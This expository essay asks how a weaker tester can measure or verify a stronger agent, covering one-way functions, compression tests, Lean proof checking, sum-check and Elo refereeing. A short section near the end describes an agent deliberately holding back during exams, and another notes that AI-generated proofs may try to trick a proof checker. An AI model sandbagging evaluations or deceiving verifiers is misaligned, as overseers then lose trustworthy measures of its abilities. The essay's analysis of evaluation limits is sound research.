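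So this predictor eventually learns every sequence a feasible tester can write. If two agents with unlimited computing power both run this search, the tester can't tell them apart by which of its sequences they learn.

The tester could still compare how many mistakes agents make before they learn the sequence, but good predictors make few. Suppose the sequence comes from a program of at most 40 bits with a known time limit. An agent that runs all such programs and takes a majority vote among those that still match will make at most 40 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining programs.

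Legg considers limiting only the running time of the program that generates the sequence, but finds that this makes the problem trivial because a short predictor can then learn every sequence. He suggests limiting both the predictors and the programs that generate the sequences, and perhaps also considering how quickly a predictor learns. Real agents have limited time, so a tester may be able to tell them apart even if it has much less time itself.

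### Making a pattern costs less than finding it

Suppose the tester picks a 40-bit program, runs it for a million steps and shows the agent the output. If the agent knows nothing else about the program, it can use Levin search, a general method for finding a program that solves a problem. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains that the search runs all programs in parallel, but halves a program's share of the time for every extra bit of length. A 3-bit program gets one step in eight, and a 40-bit program gets one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The search checks each program's output and stops at the first correct solution.

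The total time is at most 2ˡ × (t + c), where l is the program's length, t is its running time and c is the time it takes to check the result. If checking is quick, the agent in the example needs up to 2⁴⁰ × 10⁶ steps, or about 10¹⁸, while the tester needs a million. At a billion steps per second, the tester finishes in a thousandth of a second, and the agent may take about 35 years.

Each bit added to the program doubles the agent's time but adds almost no work for the tester. If the agent becomes a billion times faster, the tester can offset the speedup by using a program 30 bits longer, because 2³⁰ is about a billion.

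But the figure of 10¹⁸ steps applies only to a blind search, and the agent may not need one. The tester's program may use its million steps on a useless calculation and then print alternating ones and zeros. Or it may calculate the digits of π, which the agent may recognise. The agent can predict the next bit equally well with any other program that gives the same output, and some of these may be far shorter.

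An agent that faces many similar problems may also not need a full search for each one. Hutter describes an algorithm that looks for faster programs and for proofs that they are correct. Apart from a fixed start-up time and the time needed to calculate how long a program will take, it takes at most five times as long as the fastest program whose correctness and speed one can prove. The start-up time makes the algorithm impractical, since Hutter's formula gives more than 10³⁰² steps for a proof of 1,000 bits. Still, the algorithm shows that a tester can't establish how hard a long series of problems is by multiplying the time a blind search takes on one of them by the number of problems.

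### One-way functions and planted answers

To set tasks that are reliably hard, the tester needs a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but which no fast method can reverse. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) requires that a computer can calculate the function in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n. Reversing the function means finding an input that gives a particular output. If that output comes from a random input, the chance that any given polynomial-time algorithm succeeds, even one that makes random choices, must eventually fall below 1/n, 1/n² and 1 over every other fixed power of n as n increases.

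Factoring the product of two large primes is a well-known candidate. Multiplying 1,009 by 2,003 to get 2,021,027 takes a minute with pen and paper. Someone who has only the product and divides it by each prime in turn will succeed at the 169th attempt. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the primes. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Stephen Weis used Anthropic's AI model Claude in September 2026 to adapt factoring software for graphics processors, and then factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. This took ten days and about 30 years of processor time. An ordinary computer can make such a number in less than a second.

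In a task with a planted answer, the tester chooses the answer first and builds the question around it. Liu and Pass cite an observation by Russell Impagliazzo that one-way functions exist exactly when a polynomial-time method can produce hard problems together with their solutions, where those solutions are quick to check. Whether a weak tester can set hard problems of this kind and already know the answers therefore depends on whether one-way functions exist.

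A tester that picks random examples of a problem that is hard in general may still set an easy test. A standard problem in computer science is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every list. But Liu and Pass point out that if the list contains 1,000n random conditions, almost certainly no assignment satisfies them all. An agent that always answers "no" would therefore get nearly full marks.

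One-way functions also let a tester write hard sequences. The tester can use any one-way function to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish from coin flips. A tester who knows the seed can calculate every bit, but a polynomial-time agent without it can predict the next bit barely better than by guessing, because an algorithm that did much better could also distinguish the string from coin flips. The string is hard to predict even though, if it is much longer than its seed, it has a low Kolmogorov complexity, since the seed and the generator together form a short program for it.

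### One-way functions and time-bounded complexity

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Liu and Pass showed that one-way functions exist if and only if a certain statement about time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is true. This complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a number of steps given by a fixed polynomial in the string's length. Levin's Kt has no such fixed limit. Running every short program up to the limit is enough to compute time-bounded complexity, but it takes exponential time.

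Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when time-bounded complexity is "mildly hard-on-average". This means that, for some polynomial p, every polynomial-time algorithm gets the complexity wrong for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings once n is large enough. If p(n) is n² and 1,000 is large enough, such an algorithm is wrong about at least one in a million 1,000-bit strings. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates the theorem for every polynomial time limit of at least (1 + ε)n steps, for any fixed ε > 0.

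The condition requires only a small share of errors because an algorithm can easily get close to the right answer by reporting the string's length, since most strings have no pattern. For 1,000-bit strings, this estimate is within about 20 bits for all but roughly one string in a million. The hard cases are the rare strings with a pattern. Liu and Pass show that a fast algorithm that did even slightly better than this estimate could be used to break one-way functions.

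Half of their proof builds a one-way function from the hardness of computing a string's complexity. The function takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program up to the time limit, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program printed. It is easy to compute, but reversing it requires finding an ℓ-bit program that prints a given string. Someone who could do this reliably could find any string's complexity by trying every value of ℓ and taking the smallest one that works.

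That person would also have to succeed on most random strings, not just on typical outputs of the function. Liu and Pass show that the function produces each n-bit string with at least the probability that coin flips would, divided by a factor proportional to n. A method that fails rarely enough on the function's outputs must therefore succeed on most random strings.

The other half of the proof starts from a pseudorandom generator. The generator's outputs have lower complexity than nearly all strings of coin flips, so an algorithm that could compute the complexity of every string could tell the two apart. But an algorithm that is wrong about a small share of strings could be wrong about all the generator's outputs, because they are rare. Liu and Pass solve this with a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and preserves nearly all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common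 enough that an algorithm with few errors overall must be right about many of them.

Liu and Pass also show that the equivalence holds when the algorithm must find the shortest program, not just its length. If finding that program were easy on average, a tester could quickly grade most sequence puzzles, but one-way functions would not exist, so the tester couldn't rely on planted answers to make puzzles hard. If finding it is hard, the tester can hide patterns from a fast agent. The tester then knows a short program for each string it made, but has no fast and reliable way to grade strings from elsewhere.

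### What if one-way functions do not exist?

"Pessiland" is Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which some problems with quickly checkable solutions are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) shows that machine learning would be easy there, because without one-way functions, a single polynomial-time algorithm can learn to predict the output of any polynomial-time program without knowing the program. If the program tosses coins and keeps a secret internal state, the algorithm learns the right probabilities. Conversely, if such an algorithm exists, there are no one-way functions.

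The algorithm is a fast counterpart of Solomonoff's method. It chooses a continuation with approximately the probability that a random program would print it within a time limit. The number of observations it needs is proportional to the length of the secret state. For a 1,000-bit secret, the formula gives about a million observations, times an unknown constant, for predictions within 0.1 of the right distribution 90 percent of the time.

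A weak tester would lose much of its advantage if one-way functions don't exist. Hirahara and Nanashima give the example of a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set that sometimes reports an item as present when it isn't. An attacker tries to find such an item. They conclude that without one-way functions, a legitimate user building a filter that resists attack would have to spend more than any fixed power of the attacker's time. The party that sets the problem would then need more computing power than the party that solves it.

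The tester might still have a useful advantage. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because polynomial time can be long. If predicting a sequence took the cube of the time needed to write it, an agent would need 10¹⁸ steps to predict a sequence from a tester that ran for a million, as in the example of Levin search.

Hirahara and Nanashima also prove that a fast program almost never produces a string that has a short, very slow program but no comparably short fast one. This holds whether or not one-way functions exist. If the time limit is a million steps and the tester's own running time is much shorter, the chance that the limit adds more than 50 bits to a string's effective description length is about one in a billion, up to a constant factor. A weak tester therefore can't expect to produce strings that only a slow program can describe briefly, though it can still hide a seed behind a one-way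 function.

*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, by Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), shows without unproven assumptions that a polynomial-time algorithm can predict a sequence of bits with any fixed accuracy if and only if the sequence can be efficiently compressed, one block at a time, to nearly the smallest average length that its randomness allows. For the tester, this means that a sequence generated by a short program is easy only if the agent also has a fast way to exploit the pattern as the bits arrive.

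### How safe is the assumption?

If one-way functions exist, then P does not equal NP, which means that some problems are slow to solve even though their solutions are quick to check. If P equaled NP, every function that is fast to calculate would also be fast to reverse, because it is quick to check that an input gives a particular output. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 28 November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists expect P and NP to differ.

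A proof that P and NP differ would not guarantee that the tester could set a hard task. The hard problems might be too rare to find, or, as in the hypothetical world called Pessiland, they might be common but impossible to produce quickly together with their answers. A proof that P equals NP might not help the agent much either, because, as Basu and Sabin note, it need not provide a method fast enough to use. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of n bits runs in polynomial time, but it would take 10¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of ten bits.

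On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that it concerns circuits that can only add and multiply. Small circuits of this kind can compute the determinant of a table of numbers but not the permanent, which has the same formula with every minus sign changed to a plus. P versus NP remains open because ordinary computers can manipulate bits in any way, so they may have shortcuts that these circuits lack. After the proofs came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP now seemed close.

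In practice, the tester has to rely on particular functions, and a strong agent may find a weakness in them that people have missed. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found one in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, in about 60 hours of largely independent work. Experts had missed it in two years of review. The attack reduced the work needed to break HAWK's smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, so a tester who had set breaking that version as a task would have overestimated its difficulty by a factor of about 67 million.

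Other candidates have been harder to break. In November 2026, Kovacs reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that attacks on 1,024-bit products of two primes had become cheaper, but that products of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. A large enough quantum computer could factor these too, so cryptographers are moving to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 1 December 2026, Martin reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an Anthropic model had found a new quantum attack on some lattice schemes, but that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. A panel of cryptographers found no new attack for conventional computers.

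A broken function does less harm in a test than in encryption. An agent that finds the weakness has still solved the task, possibly in a more impressive way than the tester intended. But the tester can no longer rely on its estimate of how much computation the solution required.

### Tasks that are hard for everyone

Coin flips are even harder to predict than pseudorandom bits, but like other patternless sequences, they don't distinguish stronger agents from weaker ones, because every agent can expect to get half of them right. Over 10,000 flips, luck typically moves a score by half a percentage point, so the luckiest of 1,000 agents would probably get about 51.6 percent.

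To separate agents, a sequence must contain a pattern that some of them can find and others can't. A pseudorandom sequence looks like coin flips to a slow agent, but an agent that can search all the seeds will find the right one and predict the rest of the sequence. If no faster attack exists, the tester can set the difficulty by choosing the length of the seed. Suppose the generator takes 1,000 steps to produce enough bits to test a seed, and the agent performs a billion steps per second. Searching all 30-bit seeds would take the agent about 18 minutes, and searching all 50-bit seeds would take about 36 years.

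A tester could set such sequences with longer and longer seeds, and report the longest seed at which the agent still succeeds. This would let a weak tester measure an agent with far more computing power, though the score may reflect that power more than the agent's reasoning. Ordinary patterns that an agent can learn from experience would show more about its intelligence, but the tester has no comparable way to control their difficulty.

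### Why a proof can't replace the test

Legg shows that even a tester with access to the agent's program can't replace the exam with a proof of what the agent can learn if the agent is a very powerful predictor. For any consistent formal system that can express such claims, there is a number m such that, for any n above m, the system can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Infinitely many predictors do learn all those sequences, so the claim is true of each of them but can't be proved in that system.

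The argument applies the proof of Chaitin's theorem to predictors instead of strings. If such a proof existed for a large enough n, a program much shorter than n bits could find it and print the predictor. That is impossible, because the predictor must have a complexity of about n bits.

Legg estimates that m is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, and concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. But the theorem covers claims about all sequences up to a given complexity, including those that would take an extremely long time to generate. A tester may still be able to prove something about the sequences it can produce, as Legg did in proving that the short predictor learns every sequence that takes little computation to generate.

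## How can a weaker tester check an answer it could not have found?

A tester who plants an answer already knows it, but when nobody knows the answer in advance, the tester has to judge whatever the agent submits, often without the computing power to find an answer itself. The tester can ask the agent for evidence to support its answer. An agent that has found a pattern can submit a program that reproduces the data, and an agent that has proved a theorem can write out the proof for a computer to check. If a written proof would be too long to read, the tester can ask the agent random questions about it.

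### Running the answer

In a compression test such as SuperARC, the tester runs the short program or formula that the agent submits and compares the output with the given string. The tester doesn't need to understand the program or know how the agent found it.

In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 74-byte (592-bit) string. Some of its numbers are arbitrary, but others follow a rule, such as 110, 113, 116 and so on. The file compressor gzip can't shorten the string. A program that lists the arbitrary numbers and generates the rest takes 320 bits in a small programming language they designed. Running the program proves that the string's Kolmogorov complexity is at most 320 bits plus the length of an interpreter for that language on the reference machine. It doesn't prove that the program is the shortest, and no general method could, because Kolmogorov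 complexity is uncomputable.

The tester learns even less from a failed run. The agent may have made a small mistake in a good program, or the program may be correct but slow. Yoran and colleagues stop every program after five seconds, so one that would have printed the right string in the sixth second counts as a failure. The tester then knows only that this program didn't work in time, not how complex the string is.

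The KoLMogorov Test asks language models to write such programs, usually in Python, for pieces of audio, Wikipedia text and human DNA. Most of the pieces are 128 bytes long. Yoran and colleagues also ran random programs in their own language to make synthetic strings, which gave them a planted answer for each one. These are some of the results:

| Model | Audio (16-bit) | DNA | Text | Synthetic | Length of correct synthetic programs (gzip = 1) |
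|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35.6% | 24.8% | 6.5% | 33.3% | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 69.5% | 50.3% | 54.2% | 44.7% | 1.65 |
| SeqCoder-8B | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | 92.5% | 0.56 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the failures are still instructive. Yoran and colleagues sampled 25 correct programs from each model for each kind of data. On the real data, more than 95 percent just repeated the input in some form. Like the copies in SuperARC, such programs are correct but reveal no pattern, so the tester has to score a program's length as well as its correctness.

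Yoran and colleagues trained a model, SeqCoder, on a million synthetic strings and the programs that produce them. It did very well on new strings from the same generator but failed on almost all the real data. So an agent can learn one tester's way of making puzzles without learning to find patterns in other data.

Yoran and colleagues argue that nobody can game the compression score. This is largely right, because a shorter program that works is a better description of the string, however the agent found it. They also argue that agents can never exhaust the test, because there is no computable limit to compare them with. But without such a limit, it is hard to know why agents have stopped improving. If every agent stops at 320 bits, there may be no shorter program, or they may all have missed one. The tester can easily make the test harder by using longer strings. On 8-bit audio, the success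 rate of the largest Llama model fell from 47 percent for 16 bytes to 14 percent for 128 bytes.

Marcus Hutter's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* (the Hutter Prize) applies the same method to one very long string, the first gigabyte of Wikipedia. An entry's score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it. The program's size counts because an entrant could otherwise hide the text in the program. In 2017, the winning entry for an earlier, 100-megabyte version of the task had a compressed file of 15,242,496 bytes and a program of 42,448 bytes. Anything the program has learned in advance also counts toward the score. *cmix-obias*, an entry that builds on the current record holder, contains a small neural network whose trained weights take up 23,002 bytes, so the network improves the score only if it shrinks the compressed file by more than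 that.

Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set a record of 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original size, in September 2024, and it still stood in April 2026. They beat the previous record by 1.59 percent and received €7,950. A new winner has to improve on the record by at least 1 percent, using less than 10 gigabytes of memory and about 50 hours of computing time. Between July 2019 and April 2026, the best result fell by only 5 percent. The text may be close to its limit, or there may be a much better method that no one has found yet.

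The tester in this contest may have to run a program for 50 hours to confirm an entry. The tester doesn't have to find the program, but still needs enough time and memory to run it.

### Checking a formal proof

Some claims cover infinitely many cases, so testing individual cases cannot confirm them. The agent can instead submit a formal proof in a language such as Lean, writing down the definitions, the statement and every step of the argument. A program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. This check requires no insight, because the agent has already found the argument.

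If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms. A rejected proof has a gap or an error, but the flaw may be easy to repair, and the statement may still be true.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Someone who forgets these conventions can state a different claim from the one they meant. A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes.

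An agent could also try to trick the software. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones. It recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases. Someone the tester trusts writes the statement to be proved in a separate file. Comparator then builds the agent's proof in a sealed environment, replays it through the kernel, and checks that it proves exactly that statement. The tester must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator, the sealed environment and the person who wrote the statement.

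OpenAI's proof of 24 November 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 illustrates the division of labour. The schoolbook method of multiplying two n by n tables of numbers takes about n³ multiplications, so its exponent is 3. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts how Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969 and others had lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected the lowest possible value to be 2. In October OpenAI published a method that reaches 9/4, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm for it. The November proof shows that no method can have a lower exponent. Trial runs could not establish this, because it is a claim about all possible methods.

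Maier describes the formal statement as short and readable. It defines a method as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each as one unit, and requires the output to equal the product exactly. The proof is much longer. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that the group Go Check Yourself rebuilt 257,771 lines of Lean and that two separate checkers accepted them. A person can therefore read the statement and leave checking the proof to a program.

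The statement covers only some of OpenAI's 111-page paper, which also allows division and gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for each size of table. Maier notes that Lean checked neither part, although Strassen had shown in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems.

Go Check Yourself also extended the formal proof to ordinary logic circuits. Part of OpenAI's argument sets a minimum size for certain networks that detect duplicates in a list, and the paper derives a similar minimum for circuits, but the Lean proof covered only the networks. Go Check Yourself constructed a working circuit in Lean as well, because a minimum size for "every circuit that does the job" would be trivially true if no such circuit existed.

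In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that every smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to that sphere in the stricter, smooth sense. A single exception refutes the conjecture, and the formal theorem checked by the proof checker Lean establishes that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that OpenAI also claims in its six papers that there are infinitely many exceptions, which the formal theorem does not cover. Because the Lean proof uses a different method from the lead paper, Lean's check confirms that the conjecture is false, but not that the lead paper's argument is correct.

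People have to compare the formal statement with the conjecture. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) traces the statement to one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. An exception is defined as a smooth space that matches the sphere topologically but not smoothly. Each part of this definition depends on further definitions, which people also have to read.

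Without a formal proof, the tester needs experts to check the answer. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's results up to 7 October, lists 73 papers in theoretical computer science alone and repeats OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". According to Maier, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers in October after a sign error was found. None of them had a formal proof.

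### Asking random questions

A proof checker has to process every line, which can be too much for a weak tester. Random questions can make checking much cheaper.

Matrix multiplication is a simple example. To check whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, the tester picks a column of random whole numbers between 1 and a million. It multiplies B by this column and A by the result, then separately multiplies C by the original column. The two results are always equal if C is correct, and they differ with a probability of at least 999,999 in a million if C is wrong anywhere. Rūsiņš Freivalds published this kind of check in the 1970s.

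For matrices with n rows, the check takes about 3n² multiplications. With 10,000 rows, that is 300 million. Computing the product takes at least 500 million by OpenAI's minimum, and a trillion by the schoolbook method. With 100 million rows, OpenAI's minimum is about 17 times the number of multiplications in the check. The gap is modest, but it doesn't depend on the existence of one-way functions or any other unproven assumption about hard problems.

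In an interactive proof, the tester checks an agent's claim by asking a series of random questions, each of which can depend on the earlier replies. If the claim is true, an agent that follows the rules convinces the tester with high probability. If the claim is false, no agent has more than a small chance of convincing the tester, whatever its computing power.

### The sum-check protocol

One interactive proof, the sum-check protocol, lets the tester check a sum that has far too many terms to add up. As a small example, suppose g(x, y) = x² + 3xy + 2y, and the agent claims that the values of g add up to 9 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 2, 1 and 6. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, a prime number, so the tester keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101.

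1. The agent adds up the terms for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open. It sends the resulting formula, 2x² + 3x + 2.
2. The tester puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 2 and 7, which add up to 9 as claimed. It then picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 5, for which the formula gives 67.
3. The agent now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 67. It sends the formula for g(5, y), which is 17y + 25.
4. The tester puts in y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 25 and 42, which add up to 67. It then picks a random y, say 7, for which the formula gives 144, or 43 modulo 101.
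5. The tester calculates g(5, 7) itself. It also gets 144, or 43, and accepts the claim.

Suppose the agent falsely claims a sum of 10. It can't send the true formula, whose values add up to 9, so it might send 2x² + 4x + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 8. At x = 5 this gives 72 instead of 67. The agent then has to defend another false claim, that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 72. It can send 22y + 25, whose values at 0 and 1 are 25 and 47. At y = 7 this gives 179, or 78 modulo 101. The tester calculates that g(5, 7) is 43 and rejects the claim.

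A false claim can pass only if the tester picks a number at which the false formula agrees with the true one. Two different formulas with no power higher than x² agree at no more than two of the 101 numbers, and two with no power higher than x agree at no more than one. As long as the tester rejects formulas with higher powers, the total chance that a false claim passes is at most 3 in 101.

With 50 variables, the sum has about 10¹⁵ terms, but the tester needs only 50 rounds and one calculation of g. If the tester replaces 101 with a prime of about 2 × 10¹⁸ and no variable has a power above 2, the agent's chance of cheating successfully is about one in 2 × 10¹⁶.

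To apply sum-check to logic, we write 1 for true and 0 for false. "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A list of conditions then becomes a polynomial that equals 1 when all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise, so summing it over all assignments of 0s and 1s counts the solutions. An agent can prove that a solution exists by showing one. It can also use sum-check to prove that none exists, by proving that the count is 0.

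The agent could prove that no shorter program prints the string within a given time limit, because this amounts to proving that the number of such programs is 0. A compression test can't establish this by running programs. Chaitin's theorem still rules out most proofs of this kind when there is no time limit. Even with a limit, the proof could require too much computation, since the tester's work grows with the time limit and the agent may have to try every shorter program.

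### What interaction can establish

In 1990, Adi Shamir built on the sum-check protocol to prove that every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory has an interactive proof, even if solving it takes exponential time. The tester needs only polynomial time. Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can solve every problem that has such a proof. Computer scientists write this result as IP = PSPACE.

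For an intelligence test, this means the agent being tested can supply the correct answers. Suppose the environment is known, runs quickly, and ends after 20 turns with 10 possible actions each. A weak tester can't compare all 10²⁰ sequences of actions, but an agent that has found the best score can convince the tester that no strategy does better. The agent can also prove that a move in a game is best against every reply, as long as the rules limit the number of moves.

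In Shamir's construction, even an honest agent may need exponential time. Jin (2024) contrasts such agents, which have unlimited resources, with the "muggles" that Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced in 2008, named after the people without magic in Harry Potter. In the full version of their paper, *Delegating Computation* (2017), the agent needs only polynomial time and the tester's time is nearly proportional to the length of the input. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* calls proofs with these two properties "doubly efficient".

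The protocol treats a computation as a circuit with many layers, each of which takes its inputs from the one below. The agent first claims a value for the output. Sum-check converts this into a claim about the layer below, then the one below that, until only a claim about the original input remains, which the tester can check on its own. The tester's work increases with the number of layers, so the protocol saves a lot of work when many processors could share the computation, but little or none when each step has to wait for the one before.

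A tester can also lack data rather than computing time. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, describes a seller offering a machine learning model with 80 percent accuracy. The buyer can check that figure to within five percentage points using fewer than a thousand labelled examples. But this check doesn't show whether another model would reach 95 percent.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, study how a seller can prove to a buyer that a model is nearly as good as the best one in a given class. For one class of models, the buyer needs far fewer examples to check this than to train a model, but for another, checking takes as many examples as training, up to a logarithmic factor. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, prove that checking always needs at least about the square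 root of the number of examples that training needs. If training takes a million examples, checking takes at least about a thousand, ignoring constant factors.

### Checking a quantum computer

When a quantum computer factors a number, an ordinary computer can confirm the answer by multiplying the factors. There may be no such shortcut when the quantum computer simulates a molecule, and an ordinary computer may be far too slow to repeat the simulation. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) shows how an ordinary computer can check the answer to any yes-or-no question that a quantum computer can answer efficiently.

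The evidence for such an answer is a quantum state of many qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. The tester could check the answer by measuring each qubit in one of two ways. But it has no quantum equipment, so it has to let the agent do the measuring, and the agent could invent the results. Mahadev's protocol makes this very hard:

1. The tester secretly chooses a type of measurement for each qubit and sends the agent a function to apply to it. For one type of measurement, each output of the function comes from two different inputs, and for the other type it comes from only one. The agent can't tell which kind of function it has received.
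2. The agent applies the functions and reports the outputs. This largely commits it to a particular quantum state.
3. The tester chooses at random between a test and a real measurement. In a test, it asks the agent for an input that leads to each reported output and checks the replies. In a real measurement, it asks for the results and decodes them with a secret key.

The tester's key lets it find both inputs behind an output. The agent can't find both, so it can't tamper with the results after it has committed itself. The whole exchange takes only four messages, according to *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026).

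Mahadev's protocol relies on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors, in which one has to recover secret numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. The protocol works only if the agent can't solve this problem, so the tester has to assume a limit on the agent's abilities to trust a pass. Sum-check doesn't require this assumption, because it works even against an agent with unlimited computing power.

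### The Turing test as an interactive proof

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Stuart Shieber used these ideas to defend Turing's imitation game. The philosopher Ned Block had objected that a machine without any intelligence could pass by looking up each reply in a huge table of sensible conversations. Shieber answered that the table would grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. If the judge had only ten possible remarks at each of 100 turns, the table would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A machine that keeps giving sensible replies to unpredictable questions must therefore produce them by some method more compact than a lookup table.

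Shieber concluded that passing a long enough test is such strong statistical evidence of intelligence that the remaining doubt makes no practical difference. His argument works well against the lookup table but is weaker against a compact program that has learned to impress judges, because no theorem limits that program's chance of passing the way one limits a false formula's chance of passing sum-check.

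### Why a score is only a lower bound

All these methods require the agent to try to convince the tester. In sum-check, the tester gives the same rejection to an agent that can't calculate the sum and one that deliberately sends a wrong formula. If the agent doesn't follow the rules, the definition of an interactive proof doesn't guarantee that the tester will accept a true claim. An agent that can search 50-bit seeds can stop at 30 bits, and the tester will correctly report that it reached 30.

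A score therefore shows that the agent can do at least that well. A more powerful tester would have the same problem, because knowing the right answer doesn't reveal whether an agent that gave a wrong one could have done better. This problem doesn't arise for Υ, which measures only what the agent does. But if an agent holds back only during exams, its estimated Υ will be lower than its behaviour elsewhere would justify.

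Even the lower bound depends on assumptions. A certificate shows that the answer is right, but not that the agent found it. The agent may have copied a short program from a website or received a formal proof from someone else. The task may also have been easier than the tester believed.

An agent can prove the highest possible score on a task, but not the highest score it could reach itself. If it proves that 0.4 is the best possible score and then scores 0.4, the tester knows that no agent could have done better. If it scores 0.3, the tester knows a better strategy exists, but not whether the agent could have used it.

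## Can strong agents test each other under a weak referee?

A small program can referee chess games between players who would beat it every time. It can check that each move is legal, recognise checkmate, and rank the players from the results of many games.

The opponents then do part of the tester's job by setting the problems on the board. The referee can be weak as long as the pool contains rivals about as strong as the agent. The strongest player in the pool has no such rival, so only weaker players test it.

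### How Elo ratings work

The Elo system, which chess federations use, gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two numbers. If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

Players with equal ratings expect 0.5 each. A lead of 100 points raises the expected score to 0.64, and a lead of 400 points raises it to 0.91. After the game, each player's rating changes by

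step size × (actual score − expected score).

Suppose the step size is 20 and a player rated 1,800 beats one rated 2,000. The weaker player's expected score was 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24, so the winner gains 20 × (1 − 0.24) = 15.2 points and rises to 1,815.2, while the loser drops to 1,984.8. If the stronger player had won, it would have taken only 4.8 points from the weaker one.

After a tournament, the referee can instead calculate all the ratings at once by finding the values that make the whole set of results most probable. Either way, the calculation is small and works for chess or any other contest in which the referee can tell who won.

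### Programs as opponents

*Turing Tests with Turing Machines* (Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, 2012) considers a version of Turing's imitation game in which programs replace the people, both as judges and as the subjects to imitate. It suggests that games between programs could produce intelligence scores, as an alternative to testing one agent at a time.

One candidate is matching pennies, the game in Hibbard's hierarchy of predictors and evaders. The referee only has to compare two bits. But as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out, a player with a source of truly random bits wins half the rounds in the long run against any opponent. Someone tossing a coin would therefore tie with even the best predictor, so a game can be very easy to referee and still fail to separate strong players from weak ones.

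The tester also has to find intelligent opponents, and a program drawn at random using Solomonoff's weights is extremely unlikely to behave intelligently. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think this may be why simple Q-learning matched people in the 2011 trial, since human intelligence developed among other intelligent agents and the test environments contained none.

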